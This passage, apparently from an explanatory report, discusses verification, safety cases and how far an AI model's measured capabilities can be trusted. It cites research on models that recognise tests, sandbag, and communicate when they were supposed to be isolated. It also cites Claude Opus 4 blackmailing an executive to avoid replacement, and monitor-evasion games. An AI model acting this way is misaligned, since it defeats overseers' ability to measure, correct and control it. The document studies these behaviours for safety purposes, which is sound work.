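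Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model may be easier to understand than the AI that acts in the world, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well. That is plausible for a power converter or a network protocol. For an assistant that deals with millions of people, the world model would have to include how people respond to what the assistant says, and that model might be no easier to check than the assistant. Allowing for every possible human response would avoid the need for prediction, but the verifier might then reject almost any useful output.

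Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. The proposal can avoid this problem by verifying each output instead of the network that produced it. For example, an untrusted AI could write a program, and a checker could verify the program before anyone runs it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems people deploy under their scheme won't be neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it can't, people will still want to use some systems that have no proof.

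By 2026 the supporters had come close to Hatfield-Dodds's main point. Nora Ammann directs a British research programme that Dalrymple started. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit carefully.

### The same argument about ordinary programs

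Computer scientists had a version of this dispute decades earlier. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that one can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about a program running on a physical machine. Fetzer concluded that completely reliable verification was "not even a theoretical possibility".

In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, a group of verification researchers protested that they had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019) argues in *Fetzer* that verification can't be impossible, because if every program meets a specification, proving that a given program meets it is trivial. This defeats the claim as Fetzer worded it, but it gives engineers little reassurance, since the driving controller that never brakes also passed its verification.

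Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, took a more useful approach by examining a real case, the Viper microprocessor. Researchers at the UK Ministry of Defence designed Viper for safety-critical uses and intended from the start for others to verify it formally. Cohn, who worked on the proofs, explained what formal proof could and couldn't establish about such a chip. According to Paulson, in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Cohn was criticizing misleading claims that exaggerated what the researchers had verified.

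Paulson answers Fetzer by pointing to physics. Newton's theorems are about a mathematical model, and engineers used them to land people on the moon. Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks that verification makes testing unnecessary, and practitioners don't think so. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still test several things:

- code that the proof takes for granted;
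- configurations that the proof doesn't cover;
- whether the verified functions do what users intended;
- speed and timing;
- how the kernel works with other software.

Paulson also mentions a study that found bugs only in the unproved parts of a verified compiler, so the proofs apparently did remove the errors they covered. Fetzer's argument therefore shows that a guarantee about a running program is conditional, but not that it is worthless. The condition is also unusually easy to meet for software, because manufacturers build computer hardware to behave like its digital model, whereas nobody built the human body to match a model.

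### Specifying harm

Even a perfect world model wouldn't help if the specification were wrong. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims two theoretical limits. The first is that even simplified versions of the problem a system faces in verifying the meaning of its own behavior are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This limits general methods but doesn't prevent engineers from verifying systems designed to be easy cases. Chip makers routinely use solvers for NP-complete problems to check their circuits.

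Young's second claim is that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. This is the closest the debate comes to a true impossibility result. If Young is right, no one can write the most ambitious specification that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, which would capture everything humans want in every context. Dalrymple and colleagues already regard harm as vague and warn that a strong optimizer can exploit the gap between a specification and its purpose.

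But the claim is about one kind of specification. "Never synthesize an unsigned sequence" is a complete rule, even though it is an imperfect stand-in for "never cause harm". Young recommends physical limits that hold whatever the software does. A fuse, for example, cuts off the current no matter which program is running. Someone still has to fit a fuse with the right rating, and a fuse can't stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice.

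### What the research programmes had produced by 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into the programme that Ammann now directs. The programme began in 2024 to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical operations, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees. It was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

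The programme has since given up parts of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says it cancelled a project to train specialized AI for the task because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. Ammann reports that £18 million went instead to software tools for modeling and proof, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

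ARIA then dropped the planned second round of funding for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. The first-round projects continued. In one, on medicine supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and began working with companies on possible uses. This work prepares for a guarantee, but ARIA reports no AI system that already controls a physical process under one.

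The change of plan postpones the hardest test of the programme's original idea. It doesn't show that such a system is impossible, since ARIA's stated reasons are speed and urgency. The programme's first target is now cybersecurity, where there is already some evidence of success. In an earlier American military project, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

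A firewall handles data in known formats, so its specification doesn't need a model of human bodies or society. It still runs on physical chips and relies on someone choosing the right rules. ARIA's 2026 funding call therefore had two tracks, one for teams that build and verify security-critical components and one for teams that attack them.

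## What AI safety arguments assume about a model's capabilities

Developers of general-purpose AI models usually argue in prose, supported by test results, that a model is safe, and rarely try to prove it. Engineers call such an argument a *safety case* if it sets out, claim by claim, why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Like a barrier proof, a safety case holds only if its premises are true, and for AI systems several of those premises are about what the model can or cannot do.

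A recent example is the *Risk Report* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in August 2026. Its argument about misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers didn't intend, has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to pursue a harmful aim without anyone noticing. Another is that if a model were misaligned throughout without Anthropic knowing, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also claims that the company's list of ways harm could occur is good enough.

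Anthropic called the pilot document it wrote in 2025 a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because it described the existing level of risk. A safety case would argue that the risk had reached a level fixed in advance. Either document's conclusion can be wrong if the model is more capable than its developer believes.

### Two claims that depend on capability

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, let it deploy a model on either of two grounds. The model's capabilities could be far enough below a danger threshold, or they could be above it with the required safeguards in place. Each ground rests on a *capability assumption*, a premise about what the model can do:

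- The *inability claim* is that the model can't do the harmful thing.
- The *safeguard claim* is that the safeguards are sufficient for a model of this ability.

AI control protocols aim to keep a model safe even if it is misaligned. They depend on the claim that their safeguards are sufficient given the model's capabilities. A protocol that is sufficient for one model may not be sufficient for a more capable one.

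The inability claim is attractive because if a model can't carry out a harmful plan, its aims don't matter much and nobody has to know them. Anthropic accepts in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that an early argument against sabotage by AI may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As sabotage becomes harder to rule out, the company expects the argument to need other support, such as monitoring, code review and evidence about the model's tendencies.

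The same policy shows why safeguards have to match ability. One threshold covers models that could significantly help a person with a basic technical education make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. A higher one covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to make a new type. Anthropic expects the higher threshold to require similar protections but "to a higher standard", because better-equipped groups would be trying to misuse the model. If a developer wrongly places a model below the higher threshold, the inability claim is false and the safeguards are probably too weak. A wrong friction value similarly spoiled the car filter's check twice.

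Developers sometimes support a claim about a model's capabilities by comparing it with another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This saves work because the risk analysis of the stronger model can cover the weaker one too, but any mistake in that analysis then affects both. Anthropic also meant its pilot argument to apply to future models within a stated scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Such a scope works like an uncertainty set, and someone has to measure each new model to know whether it falls inside.

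These claims now matter beyond one company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### How testers estimate what a model can do

Testers can't observe a dangerous ability directly, so they choose tasks that stand in for it. They give the model instructions, tools, a time limit and a number of attempts, then compare its score with a threshold or with human performance. Trying to get the model's best performance is called *elicitation*. Developers do much of this testing, but governments do some too. The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

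Anthropic's CoBench test consists of real research tasks from inside the company. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) that an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 85% for Anthropic's human researchers. The company concluded that its models had not yet replaced its research staff, especially the more senior researchers.

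A success on such a test shows that the model has the ability. A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with those instructions, those tools and that many attempts. A test score is therefore a lower limit on ability, while an inability claim needs an upper limit. Testers have to bridge the gap with a margin:

measured ability + what the test missed + what has changed since < the danger threshold

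Real abilities don't add up this neatly, but the inequality shows where a capability estimate can go wrong. A test can miss abilities if elicitation is weak or the model recognizes that it is being tested. New tools and growth between tests can then add abilities that the estimate doesn't include.

Some arguments about a model's capabilities rely on evidence weaker than a test. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research relied partly on a survey of how the company's staff used its models. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's reasons included the survey's sample size and wording, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied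 substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites.

### Weak elicitation

Allowing a model more attempts can double its score. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents on 75 past machine-learning competitions and graded them against the human entrants. With one attempt at each competition, OpenAI's o1-preview did well enough for a medal in 16.9% of them. With eight attempts at each, it did so at least once in 34.1%.

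A tester has to run the extra attempts to learn the success rate over eight attempts, because it can't be calculated from the rate for one. If every attempt had an independent 16.9% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed 77% of the time, since 1 − 0.831⁸ = 0.77. The actual gain was much smaller, presumably because the model was good at some competitions and very bad at others.

The score a safety case should use depends on the harm. An employer who wants reliable work cares about the single-attempt score. If a harmful act has to succeed only once and failed attempts have little consequence, the eight-attempt score better reflects the risk, but it may still understate the risk from someone who can make a thousand attempts.

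Better prompts don't always reveal a hidden ability. In 2024, researchers trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) repeated the experiment with models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. Prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered it on a programming task. These results show that a tester who can only write prompts may have too little access to conclude that a model lacks an ability. They don't measure how often ordinary models have hidden abilities, because the researchers trained these models to hide them.

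### Tools added after the test

A language model on its own produces only text. A *scaffold* is the software around it that lets it run programs, search files and check its own work. People keep improving scaffolds after a model's release, so the model's measured ability can rise even though the model hasn't changed.

In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI reports GPT-4's results on a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source programs. GPT-4 fixed 2.7% of the bugs with an early scaffold that only looked up relevant files, and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. The first figure was a correct measurement, but anyone who used it as a limit on what GPT-4 could do would have underestimated the same model by a factor of about ten.

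Testing a model again whenever its tools change is part of the remedy. Anthropic's current policy requires a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis if a new model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks than those already covered. It doesn't list new tools for an existing model as a separate trigger, though a regular report would presumably cover them.

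A model's computing power can also differ between testing and use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The figure is informal, but even a much smaller difference would make tests with an ordinary user's computing power a poor guide to what a model can do inside the company.

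Safety cases also make assumptions about a model's surroundings, for example that the agents in a test can't contact each other. In August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating. A test of one agent working alone doesn't measure what a group can do together.

### Models that recognize a test

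An AI model can behave differently in a test if it recognizes that it is being tested, unlike the car in the friction experiments, which grips the road equally well whether or not anyone is testing it.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, scored 83%, and a group of humans scored 92%.

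A model's ability to recognize tests makes a safety evaluation less reliable only if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) found such a difference in *Agentic Misalignment*. They placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. They told the model to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

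The comparison groups runs by what the model wrote about its beliefs, which researchers didn't assign at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. What a model writes about its beliefs also may not be what drives its behavior. But the gap is large enough to make a test result hard to interpret. If a model with these two rates recognized 80% of tests and mistook 10% of real situations for tests, it would misbehave in about 16% of tests and 50% of real situations.

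The blackmail scenario measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In a capability test, the corresponding problem is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability, making the claim of inability look stronger than it is. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that it is possible that models recognize tests more often than the company believes and that they have stronger covert capabilities. The company's scaling policy does not guarantee that it can always make a strong argument against sabotage, for the similar reason that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

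### Growth between tests

A capability estimate describes one model on one date. How long it stays useful depends on how fast new models improve, and that rate was disputed in 2026.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect progress at double the earlier rate, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. A year at double the rate would bring two years' progress, or a factor of 81.

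Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was also less confident in its risk assessment than before. In a passage quoted by 新智元, the company says this was partly because its most concrete task-based tests had *saturated*, meaning they could no longer measure improvement.

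METR staff then spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the figures:

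| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analyzing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later one look faster. On the public evidence alone, a modest acceleration is still possible.

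Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but called this substantially uncertain.

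The result also bears on what Anthropic had said in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thinks these models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the acceleration just below 2 and said a higher true figure was plausible, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. With this much uncertainty, 1.97 leaves practically no margin below 2.

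In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the METR assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### How much more capable the models must be

Cotra also argues that doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. The first step of the argument can be seen in the policy's example. If computing power still grows by a factor of 3 a year, algorithms have to improve by a factor of 27 for the total to reach 81. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before.

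Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI doesn't give them more of it. In Cotra's simple model, labor and experiments matter equally, so the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labor, and making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labor. Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times as much, rising to perhaps ten because the easiest ideas are used up sooner.

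In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the square-root rule is only an assumption. But if Cotra is roughly right, a safety case based on "twice as fast" as a measure of the models' capabilities will greatly understate them.

Outsiders who test only public models can also miss part of the trend. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could suggest one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including internal models makes that reading hard to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Even public models are becoming harder to assess. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as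 they grow.

### Forecasts as a source of margin

A developer can allow for growth in capabilities by leaving a margin, but has to forecast how fast the margin will shrink. Suppose a test shows that a model is six months short of a threshold at the current rate of progress. At 1.3 times that rate, the next models would reach the threshold in about four and a half months, at twice the rate in three, and at three times the rate in two. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and a report may describe the models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If progress doubled, a six-month margin that looked sufficient to last until the next report could run out halfway through the longest interval.

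Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier predictions, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early.

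AI researchers were no better at forecasting progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-made solution to a Millennium Prize problem, though the solution still awaits formal validation. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic either.

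Todd attributes part of the error to reading test scores on the wrong scale. Going from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model scores 2% on a test of a dangerous ability, and its successor scores 4% six months later. A forecaster who expects two more points every six months will predict 10% two years after the first test. If the score keeps doubling instead, it will reach 32%. An inability claim looks safest when scores are low, so this mistake is most likely just when a developer relies on the claim.

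Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic about progress in general, and Todd's prediction for AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. A high score on FrontierMath also doesn't show that a model can do something dangerous. But for a safety case, underestimating capability growth is more serious than overestimating it. A developer that expects too much growth tests more often than necessary or adds safeguards early, while one that expects too little may keep relying on an inability claim that a new model has made false.

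Faster progress may also affect who does the testing. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI can automate research, AI systems might carry out much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. Developers would then have to consider whether the evidence for a claim about a model's capabilities was produced by that same model. The August report already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

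## How capability assumptions could be stress-tested

A developer could vary an assumption about a model's capabilities to see where a safety guarantee fails, much as an engineer can vary the friction value in a certificate to see where the car leaves the track. Researchers have already done parts of this by measuring models' abilities, having weaker models oversee stronger ones, and counting shared errors. Combining these into a test of a real safety case is still a proposal.

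### Writing the assumption as a number

The claim that a model can't carry out a long project unaided has no margin, because "long" is undefined. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows one way to quantify it. Skilled people are timed as they complete a set of software, machine-learning and security tasks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the time people needed. The *50% time horizon* is the human completion time at which the predicted success rate is 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

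A developer could then claim, for example, that a model's 50% time horizon is below 20 hours with a given set of tools. For most harms, though, 50% is the wrong success rate. The success curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale of task length, so a model that completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks should complete about 20% of 32-hour tasks. If a one-in-five chance of success is too dangerous, the safety case has to use 32 hours instead of eight.

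The horizon estimate also needs a range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks in the test. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

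The choice of tasks can matter even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures from real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so the shorter horizons may be a better guide to a messy harmful plan. A harmful task with a clear goal and an automatic check of success would be more like the benchmark.

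Some oversight schemes already include a formal capability assumption. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives every model a single capability number and assumes that accuracy rises with it. It also assumes that the judge is less capable than the stronger of the two models it judges, but doesn't specify by how much.

### Varying the real ability

Sahin and colleagues varied the assumed and the true friction independently in the grip sweep. To test an AI model's safeguards the same way, a tester would design them for one assumed level of ability, then keep them fixed while swapping in weaker and stronger models. The tester would learn the range of real abilities over which the safeguards still work often enough.

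Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did something close to this. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, pairing overseers and opponents of many different strengths. In Mafia, a party game, the overseers try to identify a hidden opponent. In debate, a judge picks the right answer after two models argue for opposite sides. The other two games are a search for a hidden flaw in a program and a role-played story in which a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping.

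They gave each model ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Each model also has a general rating, based on people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer. When two models' general ratings differ by 400 points, people should prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The table shows how often oversight would succeed across a gap of that size.

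| Game | Effect of higher general ability | Projected success at a gap of 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Helps both sides, the overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Hidden flaw | Helps both sides, the opponent more | 10.0% |
| Escape story | Helps the monitor, hardly helps the opponent | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The percentages are projections from lines fitted to the results, and they already include the benefit of working in steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the highest chance of every step succeeding.

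The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the researchers didn't tune the overseers to an assumed ability, as a full mismatch sweep would require. Their method can still show how such a sweep would produce a band. Suppose a safety case needs the overseer to succeed 90% of the time. By the Elo formula, the overseer then needs a lead of about 382 points in the game. If it leads a model of the assumed ability by 500 points, and the opponent gains 80 points in the game for every 100 points of general ability, the safety case holds until the real model's general ability is about 148 points higher than assumed.

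### When no stronger model exists

A developer's newest model may be the strongest available, leaving the tester no stronger model to use as the opponent. The tester can weaken the overseer instead, but this assumes that lowering the overseer's general ability by 100 points has the same effect as raising the opponent's by 100.

In the example, suppose 100 points of general ability add only 20 points to the overseer's ability in the game. The tester could weaken the overseer by about 590 points before its success rate fell below 90%, and would report a band four times too wide. The hidden-flaw game was lopsided in this way. In Mafia, where ability helps the overseers more, the same substitution would make the band too narrow, which is a safer mistake.

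It can also be hard to tell which overseer is weaker. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), AI supervisors could step in while another AI worked on a task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, improved the results by a net 27.5 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from the best supervisor's 29.1. The other three supervisors scored lower. The top two also wrote the most reasoning at each check, so model size may be the wrong thing to vary when testing weaker overseers.

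A sweep along one scale of capability can also miss a failure that all models share. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine models stayed near chance at a detection task that a 20-line program could perform optimally. Their shortfalls ranged from 30 to 49 points and had no detectable relation to general capability, though a sample of nine could only have revealed a strong one. Telling seven models what to compare raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. Most of the problem was therefore a missing instruction, which a stronger overseer wouldn't have fixed.

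*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) finds that a weak model's criticism can improve a stronger model's answers, even though solving or judging the task itself would be harder for the weak model. In that study, the strong model revises its answer in response to the criticism, so the result may not hold for a model that works against its overseer.

METR tested monitors more directly in an experiment described in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), where a monitor had to flag agents pursuing a second task alongside their assigned one. The report shows how detection accuracy changed with the relative strength of the monitor and the agent. METR aims to turn such results into general laws, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). If such a law still held for stronger models, a developer could use it to estimate the band for a model that doesn't exist yet.

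### Testing whether two checks fail together

Safety cases often rely on several checks. If two checks each miss 5% of dangerous actions and their failures are independent, both will miss 0.25% of them. If the second check misses half of what the first one misses, both will miss 2.5%, which is ten times as many.

Software engineers once relied on the same multiplication. In *N-version programming*, separate people write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defense program without discussing it with each other. Every version was correct on more than 99% of a million random test cases, and six never failed.

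If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 cases, but they did so on 1,255. One version from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a version from the University of California failed on all of those cases, although independence predicts less than one shared failure. Some shared mistakes were simple. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers.

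Knight and Leveson said that their result applied to one small program and did not mean N-version programming never works. Some of the method's supporters attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later, with AI agents as the programmers. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million cases, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

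Most groups did better than that average. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 must therefore have averaged about 416 failures, which is no better than a single program. Voting seems to have removed the failures unless two members of a group shared a mistake, and then it hardly helped.

Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that trend continues, using another company's model as a second check will help less as models improve.

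The study also found that a model acting as judge tends to underrate models more accurate than itself, because it can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong. If a developer uses a weaker model to grade a capability test, the scores may therefore be too low and support a false claim that the tested model lacks the capability.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes the panel is worth:

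9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

However many similar judges are added, the panel is worth fewer than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one question in 1,000. Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be debatable. But the panel was also worth only two votes on a different kind of test.

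A developer can test whether two checks fail independently by planting known violations and running the second check on those the first missed. Out of 1,000 violations, a check with a 5% miss rate will miss about 50. If the second check is independent and equally good, it should miss two or three of those 50. If it misses 25, the developer can't multiply the two miss rates in the safety case. The developer should also look at why the checks failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) includes such a step because failures that look different can have the same cause.

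This kind of test works for common failures but not for very rare ones. If two checks each miss one violation in 100,000 and fail independently, together they would miss one in ten billion, and nobody can run enough trials to confirm that. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at failure rates this low. They also think the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

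### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a safety case holds until a model's time horizon has doubled twice. It would hold for 16 months if the horizon doubles every eight months, but only eight months if the horizon doubles every four.

Estimates of the real rate have changed by about this much. METR originally found a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. After METR updated its data in early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, two doublings would take about seven months instead of 14.

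A single new model can use up much of a margin. In January 2026 the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, so a margin of two doublings would have ended at 20 hours. Cotra expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out two and a half months after the model that set the five-hour record, and its estimated horizon of 12 hours used up about 1.3 of the two doublings. The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 hours, which would have used almost none of the margin, to 66 hours, which would have been far beyond it.

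Uncertainty about the starting point can therefore matter more than uncertainty about the rate. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon equals 1.2 doublings. A developer who allows for such an error has only 0.8 of the two doublings left, or about three months at four months per doubling. Measuring the next model takes METR at least one to two weeks of that time.

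Counting doublings also assumes that each one is about equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If tasks that take people weeks include a similar range, a model could use up several doublings in quick succession.

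A test of how long a margin will last should therefore include faster progress than the developer expects. Even forecasters who expect rapid progress have been surprised. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that AI systems would probably become good enough at research in 2027 for a company to prefer them to its entire human research staff. Previously, the most bullish of the group had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%.

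### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, much of the evidence the company redacted had several plausible interpretations. A developer who decides what evidence means only after seeing it may choose the convenient reading. It is better to write down beforehand which observations would contradict an assumption and what will happen if they occur. The entries below are possible examples, not an existing standard.

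| Assumption | Observation against it | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 50% time horizon is below 20 hours | The upper end of the measured interval passes 20 hours | Use the safeguards for a more capable model |
| The monitor catches 95% of planted violations | It catches fewer with a new model | Limit what the model may do until the monitor improves |
| Two checks fail independently | The second misses far more of the first one's misses than of other cases | Stop multiplying their miss rates |
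| The margin lasts until the next review | A new model uses more than half of it | Bring the review forward |
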